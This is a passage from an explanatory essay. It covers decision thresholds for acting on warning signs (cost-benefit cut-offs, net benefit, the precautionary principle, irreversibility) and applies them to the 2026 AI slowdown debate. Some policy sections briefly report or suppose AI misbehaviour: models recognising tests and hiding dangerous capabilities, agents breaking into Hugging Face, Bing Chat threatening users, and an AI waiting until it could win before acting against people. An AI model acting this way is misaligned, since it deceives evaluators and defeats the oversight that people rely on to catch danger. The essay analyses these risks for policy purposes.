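A doctor who uses the probability of any tumour, harmless or dangerous, needs a different threshold. Only 15% of tumours are dangerous, so the average loss from an untreated tumour is about 76 instead of 500, and the threshold rises to 5.2%. Comparing the 11.6% probability of any tumour with 5.2% gives the same answer as comparing the 1.8% probability of a dangerous one with 0.8%. It would be a mistake to compare 1.8% with 5.2%, because both figures already allow for the harmless tumours.

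*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) argues that doctors risk double counting whenever they define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. For example, if a patient has had a blood clot and may have another, the doctor should treat the tendency to clot as certain, and compare the risk of a second clot with the drug's harm divided by the share of clots it prevents.

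The probability also has to be accurate as a number. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten would leave the area under its ROC curve unchanged, because the model would still rank patients in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy he needed. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes checking this directly for weather forecasts, by comparing the costs users expected when they made a decision with the costs they then incurred.

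### Where to put the cut-off

If the sign is a score, the costs also determine the best cut-off. A looser cut-off catches more cases heading for failure, each worth *eL* − *C*, but adds false positives, each costing *C*. With an intervention cost of 2, each extra catch is worth 248, which justifies up to 124 more false positives.

Moving from the strict cut-off to the middle one added about 235 false positives per catch, which is too many. The strict cut-off therefore saves more:

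| Cut-off | Cases heading for failure flagged | False positives | Net saving if *C* = 2 | Net saving if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73 | 999 | 16,106 | 12,890 |
| Middle | 90 | 4,995 | 12,330 | −2,925 |
| Lax | 98 | 19,980 | −15,656 | −75,890 |

This is consistent with the earlier result that acting on every flag from the middle cut-off saves money when *C* is 2, because 1.8% is the average chance of failure over all the flagged cases. A case that scores just above that cut-off has about a 0.17% chance of failing, well below the 0.8% threshold, but the high-scoring cases raise the average above it. When *C* is 5, acting on all the flags loses money, but acting on only the highest scores still saves money.

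To find the best cut-off exactly, suppose that loosening it a little raises sensitivity by Δ*s* and the false positive rate by Δ*f*. With base rate *b*, the change gains *b*Δ*s*(*eL* − *C*) per case and costs (1 − *b*)Δ*fC*. It is worthwhile as long as Δ*s*/Δ*f*, the slope of the ROC curve, is greater than

((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*C*/(*eL* − *C*)).

The best cut-off is where the curve's slope equals this number. In the example, the number is 999 × 2/248, or about 8. The curve has that slope at a false positive rate of 1.5% and a sensitivity of 77%. If *C* is 5, the required slope is about 20, and the best cut-off flags 0.6% of harmless cases and 67% of those that lead to failure. A case at the best cut-off has a probability of failure equal to the action threshold, so the rule for single cases and the rule for cut-offs agree.

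The cut-off should be stricter when the base rate is low and laxer when misses are costly. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example with five harmless cases for every dangerous one. If the two errors cost the same, the required slope is 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false positive, as it might in fraud detection, the slope is 1/5. They also warn that costs and base rates keep changing. The amount of fraud, for instance, changes from month to month, so a cut-off may not stay right.

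Two popular ways of choosing a cut-off ignore the costs. One is to maximise the share of cases classified correctly. When harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, never flagging a case is right 99.9% of the time, while using the sign at its middle cut-off is right only 95% of the time. The other is to maximise the Youden index, which medical researchers use widely. This picks the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. In the example, it would flag about 7% of harmless cases and save around 8,700 when *C* is 2, roughly half as much as the strict cut-off saves.

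de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, compared the Youden cut-off with one based on costs and prevalence, using data from COVID-19 antibody tests. When the two errors had unequal costs, the second method reduced the estimated cost of errors by up to 63%. The size of the gain depends on the costs and prevalence that the researchers chose, but the Youden index can be badly wrong when the disease is rare or one error is much worse than the other.

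### Net benefit

Putting a price on a missed cancer is hard. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start instead from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. Someone who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at 9%, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 10% are 1 to 9. With *n* patients and a threshold *t*, the net benefit of a test is

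(true positives/*n*) − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe a hypothetical study of 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a possible sign of prostate cancer. Doctors would normally offer all of them a biopsy, which would find aggressive cancer in 25 men and be unnecessary for the other 75. A new blood marker flags 72 of the men, including 22 with aggressive cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 25% − 75%/9, or 16.7%, for biopsying everyone and 22% − 50%/9, or 16.4%, for biopsying only the men flagged by the marker. Using the marker is therefore slightly worse than biopsying everyone at this threshold.

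| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if marker is present |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 9.5% |

The marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses 3 cancers, or about 8.3 biopsies avoided per cancer missed. It is worth using only for people whose threshold is above about 11%. No measure of accuracy could show this, because the marker's accuracy is the same in every row.

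A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so the researcher needs only a reasonable range of thresholds, not a single agreed value. An imagined urologist in the 2016 paper would refuse to biopsy anyone with less than a 5% risk, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and expects few patients to refuse one at a risk above 20%. If one strategy has the highest net benefit throughout the range, disagreement within the range doesn't matter. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, found such a case in data on 740 men. Their statistical model had a higher net benefit than biopsying all the men or none of them across the range they considered plausible, 10% to 40%.

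Net benefit is measured in true positives. In the 100,000-case example with an intervention cost of 2, the sign's net benefit is 90 − 4,995/124, or about 49.7 cases per 100,000. Using the sign is therefore as good as finding about 50 dangerous cases with no false positives. Each true positive is worth 248, so the total saving is 12,330, the same as before.

Reading the sign can take effort or do harm, and analysts can subtract that too. If doctors would do at most 30 perfectly accurate scans to find one cancer, the burden of each scan equals a thirtieth of the benefit of a true positive, or 0.033. That is more than the marker's advantage at a threshold of 20%, so a marker that required a scan would not be worth using at that threshold.

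### Waiting for more information

The action threshold is for choosing between acting now and not acting at all, but often there is a third option, to learn more first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

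Suppose staff in the invented example can take a second reading at a cost of 0.2. The reading flags 80% of cases heading for failure and 10% of harmless ones, independently of the first sign. If intervening costs 2, the lower threshold is 0.2% and the upper one is 3.1%, so a case with a 1.8% chance of failure lies between them. In such a case, acting at once saves 2.4 on average, while waiting for the second reading saves 3.1, mainly because staff avoid most of the interventions in harmless cases.

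That calculation assumes the intervention works just as well after the wait. If the intervention would prevent 50% of failures now but 30% after the delay, waiting for the reading saves only 1.7, and staff should act at once. More information is useful only if it could change the decision while there is still time to carry it out.

Shrinking lead time also raises the action threshold. If the intervention costs 2 and a failure costs 500, the threshold is 0.8% when the intervention prevents half of failures and 4% when it prevents a tenth. A warning that justified an intervention on Monday may not justify the same one on Friday, even if the failure is just as probable. People who wait for more evidence are assuming that the probability of failure will rise faster than the intervention loses its effect.

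The two-threshold rule can also lead doctors to test too little. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan traces this to the assumption that a test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. But many tests give a score, and a doctor can choose a stricter or laxer cut-off depending on how likely the disease was before the test. This makes the test more useful than the standard calculation implies.

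### Costs that fall on different people

*C* and *L* are totals, but the person who decides may bear only part of them. Suppose a factory owner pays the whole cost of an intervention, 2, but only 100 of the 500 that a failure would cost, because the neighbours bear the rest. The owner's threshold is then 4% instead of 0.8%. At 1.8%, the owner does better by waiting, although the owner and neighbours together would do better if the owner acted. Conversely, an official who takes the blame for failures but doesn't pay for precautions has a reason to act on almost any warning.

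Part of the harm from giving antibiotics to the woman with bacteria in her urine falls on other people, because using antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria. Nixon and colleagues suggest comparing the effects on the patient, on public health and on spending separately, and weighing them against each other only if they support different decisions.

Even when one person bears all the consequences, people weigh them differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number that reflects how much the patient minds that harm relative to the harm of the disease. A patient who minds it twice as much has a threshold twice as high.

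Adding up the costs also leaves out who should bear them. If an intervention costs 5,085 people 2 each and prevents 45 losses of 500, the benefits exceed the costs, but only 90 of those people were in danger. The others might accept this if any of them could have been in danger and nobody could tell in advance who was. They have a stronger complaint if the same group always bears the costs while another group benefits, or if the intervention is a punishment.

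### Decisions that affect each other

Accepting a small risk repeatedly makes at least one failure more likely, but repetition alone does not change the decision about whether to act. If each of 100 cases has a 0.7% chance of failure, just below the threshold of 0.8%, the chance of at least one failure is about 50%. Intervening in all 100 cases at 2 each would still cost 200 and prevent losses of only 175 on average.

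Acting can be worthwhile even when no single case meets the threshold, if one intervention protects many cases. A redesigned seal that works as well as 100 separate repairs is worth up to 175, so buying it for 100 is sensible even though no single repair is. An engineer who compares each case with the threshold separately will miss this option.

Decisions can affect each other in other ways. A team that can handle 1,000 interventions a month can't handle 5,000 at the same price each, so *C* rises with the number of alarms. Frequent false alarms may also make people respond less to later alarms. And if thousands of alarms all come from one faulty sensor, they are probably all false, so it is better to check the sensor than to treat each alarm as a separate warning.

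### When the loss has no limit

All the calculations so far used a loss of 500. If the loss is 500,000 and the intervention still costs 2, the threshold drops from 0.8% to 0.0008%. For a loss of 500 million, it is 8 in a billion. As *L* grows without limit, *C*/(*eL*) approaches zero, however large *C* is and however rarely the intervention works. Anyone who regards human extinction as an unlimited loss would apparently have to accept any finite cost in response to any sign of it.

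In the example, a case without a flag still has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of failing. Once the loss from a failure exceeds about 38,000, intervening in all 100,000 cases is better than intervening only in the flagged ones, so reading the sign is a waste of effort.

The objection is that such a rule can't guide anyone. Whoever describes the worst disaster wins the argument, however weak the evidence, and two people who want opposite precautions can both win it. Pascal's wager has the same structure, because even the smallest chance of an infinite reward in heaven seems to justify any sacrifice on earth.

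One reply is that real losses are finite. This works for most failures, such as a broken pump, because the damage is limited. It may not work for extinction, because a finite loss can still be large enough to push the threshold below any probability that people can estimate. By the rule of three, it would take 375 million trials without a failure to show that a risk is under 8 in a billion. Capping *L* at a lower value would raise the threshold, but all disasters above the cap would then count as equally bad, even if one killed far more people than another.

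Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some small level. People do this all the time, and it stops the most far-fetched arguments. But the result depends on how the risk is divided. If regulators ignored any chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, an industry with 100 reactors just under that level could have about one such accident a century without anyone having to act. Applying the level to the whole industry avoids this, but someone could then ask why we should stop at one industry or one century.

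 The most useful reply is to count the catastrophes that an intervention might cause. Suppose the intervention has a probability *q* of bringing about the same loss by another route. Acting then makes sense only if

*p* > *C*/(*eL*) + *q*/*e*.

As *L* grows, the first term approaches zero but the second does not. If the intervention prevents half of the catastrophes and has a 0.1% chance of causing one, the threshold never falls below 0.2%.

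Suppose a government's radar shows a possible nuclear attack, with a 1% chance that the warning is real. Launching its own missiles first could prevent the loss *L* in at most 1% of cases, and would probably cause the same loss in the other 99% by starting a nuclear war. No value of *L* can justify the launch, because a larger *L* increases both the loss prevented and the loss caused.

For a cheap precaution that could not plausibly cause a disaster, *q* is close to zero and the threshold stays very low. That seems right, since it is reasonable to take such a precaution on a weak sign. The reply helps least when an intervention is expensive and *p* and *q* are both tiny and can only be guessed, because a small change in either can reverse the decision.

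## Acting when the probability is unknown

The expected-cost rule needs a value for *p*, the probability of failure. If a failure has never happened, analysts can't estimate *p* by counting past cases. They can combine the failure rates of individual parts, as the nuclear precursor programme does, but only if those parts have failed often enough to count.

Some people think the probability of disasters caused by very advanced AI is unknown. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of such risks "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote the passage in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and criticise the wider demand for evidence that they see it as part of.

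Decision theorists distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. A casino faces risk because it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Someone who knows the possible outcomes but has no meaningful probabilities for them faces uncertainty, and someone who doesn't know all the possible outcomes faces ignorance.

A rough range for the probability may be enough to decide whether to act. If the action threshold is 0.8% and every defensible estimate lies between 2% and 20%, people should act, and they don't need to agree on a number. But if the estimates run from 0.01% to 20%, the threshold falls inside the range, and people need some other reason to act or wait.

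### The precautionary principle

Regulators who insist on proof can wait too long. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved the causal connection. By the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The precautionary principle is a response to this record, and it has weak and strong versions. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a weak version because it rules out one reason for delay but doesn't require anyone to act.

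About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They held that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also said that whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

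The best argument for precaution compares the two possible mistakes. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes this comparison for climate change. In her case "Unnecessary Expenditure", people take precautions that turn out to be pointless and waste money they could have spent on something better. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions, and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. McKinnon argues that if the nightmare is scientifically plausible, justice requires people to prevent it even though they can't say how probable it is, because it would leave the worst-off people far worse off than wasting the money would. She adds that no generation should impose on later ones conditions that it could not accept itself.

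### Choosing by the worst case

The maximin decision rule formalizes this argument by requiring the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, it would be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 points, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because its worst outcome is one point better, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

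The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 for using maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

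Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He also thinks that people who argue about climate change disagree about whether the conditions are met, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, and not about whether precaution makes sense when the conditions are met.

Gardiner's rule is harder to apply to AI than to insurance, mainly because the second condition requires people to care little about the potential gains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who agrees with him fails to meet that condition, and so does a patient with one of those diseases. The third condition is also a problem, because it requires the cautious option to have an acceptable worst case. Someone who thinks that slowing down would let a dictatorship build the technology first will deny that slowing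 down meets this condition.

Bognar (2011) objects that the rule is redundant. People who don't know the probabilities can treat all outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the best average outcome. He argues that this gives the same answers as the rule when Gardiner's conditions hold. One problem is that the probabilities then depend on how people list the outcomes. If the list is "disaster" and "no disaster", disaster gets a probability of 50%. If somebody splits it into "disaster from war", "disaster from disease" and "no disaster", the probability of disaster rises to 67%, even though there is no new evidence.

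Two rules that both sound precautionary can also give opposite advice. Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to the animals that drink there. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
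|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Minimax regret is based on how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances. Adding iron could be worse by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so adding iron is the better choice under this rule. Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people give up. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, concludes that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions about precaution better than his single rule.

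The case for precaution may not depend on probabilities being unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates an aversion to unknown probabilities from the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when their probabilities are known, and argues that the second view is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If that is right, a good estimate of the probability wouldn't remove the case for caution.

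### Irreversible choices

Economists have an argument for holding off that doesn't require special concern about the worst case. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that somebody wants to develop. Development is irreversible, but people who leave the land alone can still develop it later, when they know more about what it is worth.

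In an invented example, a company would earn 100 from a dam if it built it now and 90 if it waited five years. The dam would flood a valley that contains either species worth 160 or nothing of value, and surveys will reveal which within the five years. Let *r* be the probability that the species are there.

- Building now is worth 100 − 160*r* on average.
- Waiting is worth 90(1 − *r*), because the company will build only if the surveys find nothing.

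If the company had to choose between building now and never building, it should build unless *r* was above 62.5%. But since it can wait, it should build now only if *r* is below about 14%. People whose estimates of *r* range from 20% to 90% can therefore agree not to build yet. In this case, the argument from irreversibility settles the decision despite a very wide range of probabilities, which the expected-cost rule could not do.

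If *r* is 50%, waiting is worth 45 with the surveys and 10 without them. The difference of 35 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes the information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. If the company could learn about the valley only by building, waiting would be worth 10 and building now 20. Similarly, slowing AI development has less value if researchers can learn how to make advanced systems safe only by building them.

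The argument for holding off also depends on that choice being reversible. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when firms buy equipment that has only one use. A factory that installs expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. The same argument would then be a reason to wait before imposing the rule.

### Sunstein's objection

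Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle, arguing that it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids creating such risks forbids every option. For example, a regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease.

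Sunstein argues that many people think the principle helps them decide because they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would lose without it. They tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. They worry more about risks that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about risks that don't, such as heat waves. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability, or forget that a regulation has side effects. Some people use the principle for their own ends, such as European farmers who want protection from American competitors that grow genetically modified crops.

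Sunstein accepts regulation without proof of harm. He agrees that even a low risk may justify action, and compares this to buying insurance or a smoke alarm. He objects to looking at one risk at a time. He considers weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, trivial because everyone already accepts that absolute proof isn't necessary.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alan Randall, who finds two hidden assumptions in his argument: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, so they can forbid risking a plausible catastrophe and still permit the smaller harms that come from preventing it. The weak version isn't trivial either, since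 industries and officials have often treated a lack of proof as a reason for inaction. Daniel Steel reads it as a rule about methods, which excludes any decision procedure that would lead to inaction whenever probabilities are unknown. That would exclude ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can't start without numbers.

Defenders of early action cite case studies of early warnings that officials ignored, such as those about asbestos, as evidence that the risks are usually unequal. Those studies cover only hazards that turned out to be real, so they can't show how many early warnings were false or what it would have cost to act on all of them.

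The restricted principle works well when only one option could plausibly lead to catastrophe. When both could, Sunstein's objection applies again, because the principle rules out both options. People then have to compare the two catastrophes, as with the missile launch discussed earlier.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face this problem with general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may be unprepared for serious harm. The report doesn't recommend a policy, but it says that testing before release has become less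 reliable because it is now more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so the evidence may not improve with time.

One response is to require strong evidence before taking strong measures. Seventeen researchers argued in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that year. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. A good reason for this position is that a law based on a mistaken guess also harms people and may be hard to repeal.

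Casper and colleagues reply that such demands can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study than easily measured ones, and the companies that regulation would affect pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues say that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose.

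They also compare today's arguments with those of earlier industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of action on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change later made similar demands. The comparison shows that an industry can use calls for evidence to delay regulation, but not that such calls are usually wrong, because the examples all come from disputes where the danger was real.

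Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do, for instance by banning a certain use. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. If a government sets the size limit for registration badly, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, but officials will learn who is building what. The paper lists 15 process measures. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, and by the paper's count, none of the seven jurisdictions it examined had adopted that measure as of February 2025.

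A reporting rule fits Arrow and Fisher's argument well because it costs little, a government can repeal it, and it produces the information that makes waiting worthwhile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also supports reporting requirements that generate evidence. But reports alone don't prevent a failure. If the evidence remains ambiguous, or arrives a month before the disaster, officials still have to decide whether to impose restrictions.

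### Resilience and if-then commitments

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 for resilience over pre-emptive restriction. In the expected-cost rule, resilience mostly reduces *L*, the loss from a failure, instead of preventing particular failures. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records will recover sooner from a cyberattack, whether an AI agent or a human criminal carried it out. Such measures are useful under almost any view of AI's dangers, so people can adopt them without agreeing on *p* or giving up the technology's benefits. Resilience helps much less against a failure from which nobody could recover, so someone who considers human extinction a realistic outcome of AI development will want these measures but won't think they are enough.

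Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has promoted a middle course called if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model reaches a particular dangerous capability, the developer will have particular safeguards in place, or will delay the model until it does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified capability and risk thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, although most such efforts remain voluntary.

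The main attraction of a conditional commitment is that people who disagree about the probability of a disaster can both accept it. A sceptic who thinks models won't be able to help novices build biological weapons any time soon expects to give up nothing by agreeing. Someone who is worried gets a restriction that takes effect once models have that ability. Both also avoid paying for safeguards before anyone needs them.

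An if-then commitment works only if the developer can detect the triggering capability in time. A model that recognises a test may hide the capability, and some tests are inconclusive, so developers also need rules for unresolved evaluations. The safeguards must exist before the capability appears, so developers may have to work on them for years based on a forecast. They must also keep the commitment when breaking it would be most profitable.

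### The dispute over slowing down in 2026

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that safeguards alone were enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with similar tendencies could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

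Amodei proposed slowing progress rather than halting it. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to later try to include authoritarian countries. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers still have a lot to learn from current models and haven't yet had the time. This answers Hanemann's point about learning. If researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, a slowdown produces information as well as delay.

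Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the Anthropic CEO's call for the industry to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did pause some of its training that year.

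President Trump refused. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, slowing down risks another catastrophe, defeat by China, so precaution can support racing as easily as restraint. Amodei partly agrees. He says that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, which suggests that the international step would be hard.

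Other critics objected to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. He also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. On that view, *p* depends partly on the decision, so nobody can estimate it before deciding.

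The campaign group PauseAI goes much further than Amodei and wants an international treaty to stop development of the largest general models until there is broad consensus on how to build them safely. Positions range from that demand to Trump's refusal, and the disagreement is largely about three questions.

### Will smaller failures come first?

If AI causes many small failures before a large one, investigators can estimate the probability of a large one by counting the small ones and studying how they happened, as the nuclear programme does. Governments can then wait for this evidence without allowing an unacceptable amount of harm. Several fields have learned this way. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled about 10% of the early internet within a day. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) describes how the shock led to the first computer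 emergency response team.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans), think it would be a mistake to count on a smaller disaster as a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop. A smaller disaster would have to come from a weaker AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say they needed to build a better AI for defence as fast as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the warning signs to worsen so gradually that each one seems like old news.

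They also do not trust people to respond well to a clear warning. COVID drew the world's attention to pandemics, and scientists still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory leak, but governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. The American response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 is also discouraging, because the United States sped up its own space program.

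The Hugging Face breach was a visible failure well short of catastrophe, the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares had thought people might shrug off. It helped persuade the head of a leading AI company to call for a slowdown, but the American government did not agree to one. Cyberattacks like this one come in all sizes, so small ones will probably continue to precede large ones. But an AI that waited until it could win before acting against people would not make smaller attacks first, so we could learn little from a record of smaller incidents about when to expect it to act.

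### Can people reverse a restriction?

Nobody could undo human extinction, so if a pause is easy to lift, Arrow and Fisher's argument strongly favors pausing. Critics doubt that a pause would be easy to lift. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that AI could become taboo and humanity might never get its benefits, including help against other threats to its survival. PauseAI proposes stating in advance that development should resume once it is possible to build provably safe AI. It would also allow approved training runs so that researchers could keep learning. These precautions are sensible, but the pause will be permanent if nobody ever proves that an advanced AI is safe.

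Lifting a pause could also be dangerous. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every 2.5 years, developers would get 16 times as much computing power per dollar after a ten-year pause, and could suddenly train much more powerful models. PauseAI would therefore pause relevant hardware improvements too, which makes the restriction broader and harder to enforce. A country that paused alone might fall behind and be unable to catch up. Amodei's slower pace would be easier to reverse than a full pause, but would prevent less.

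### Who must prove what?

When the evidence is too weak to show whether a system is safe or dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers must stop if they have to prove the system is safe, but they may continue if the government has to prove it is dangerous.

PauseAI and the Wingspread group put the burden of proof on developers, while Newsom and Casado put it on those who want new rules. Either burden can be impossible to meet, because no number of safe trials proves that a more capable system will be safe, and only a disaster could satisfy a strict demand for observed evidence of mass casualties. In an earlier essay quoted by Lawfare, Amodei wrote that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". People who oppose restrictions should likewise be able to name a finding, short of a disaster,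 that would change their minds.

It also makes sense to match the burden of proof to the action. A plausible threat is enough to justify a reporting rule that is easy to comply with and that a government can repeal. A long ban on a technology that might cure diseases needs a stronger case, and so does releasing a system that nobody could withdraw.

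## Choosing a response and keeping alarms believed

The action threshold settles whether one particular intervention is better than waiting. Someone who receives a warning can usually choose from several interventions, which differ in cost, in how fast they work and in how easily people can undo them. For a factory pump with a leaking seal, the main choices are:

| Response | For the pump | Cost | Speed | How to undo it |
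|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe more closely | Check the seal every hour instead of every week | Staff time | Starts at once, but prevents little by itself | Return to weekly checks |
| Confirm with a second test | Measure the vibration | The test, plus any harm during the wait | Minutes to days | Usually nothing to undo |
| Limit exposure | Run at half pressure and keep people out of the room | Some of the output | Minutes | Restore the pressure |
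| Pause | Switch off until an engineer has inspected the pump | All of the output for now | Minutes, if the person on duty may do it | Restart the pump |
| Stop | Take the pump out of service for good | The pump and its future output | Minutes to switch off, weeks to replace | Buy another pump |

Apart from the second test, each of these has its own cost *C* and prevents its own share *e* of failures, so each has its own threshold, *C*/(*eL*). Suppose a failure costs 500, as before, and the responses have these invented costs and effects:

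| Response | Cost | Failures prevented | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe more closely | 0.05 | 5% | 0.2% | From 0.2% to 0.76% |
| Limit exposure | 1 | 30% | 0.67% | From 0.76% to 2% |
| Pause | 5 | 70% | 1.4% | From 2% to 28% |
| Stop | 40 | 95% | 8.4% | Above 28% |

At a 1.8% chance of failure, pausing saves 1.2 on average compared with doing nothing, but limiting exposure saves 1.7, so it is the better choice. An engineer who checks only whether pausing is better than doing nothing will choose too drastic a response.

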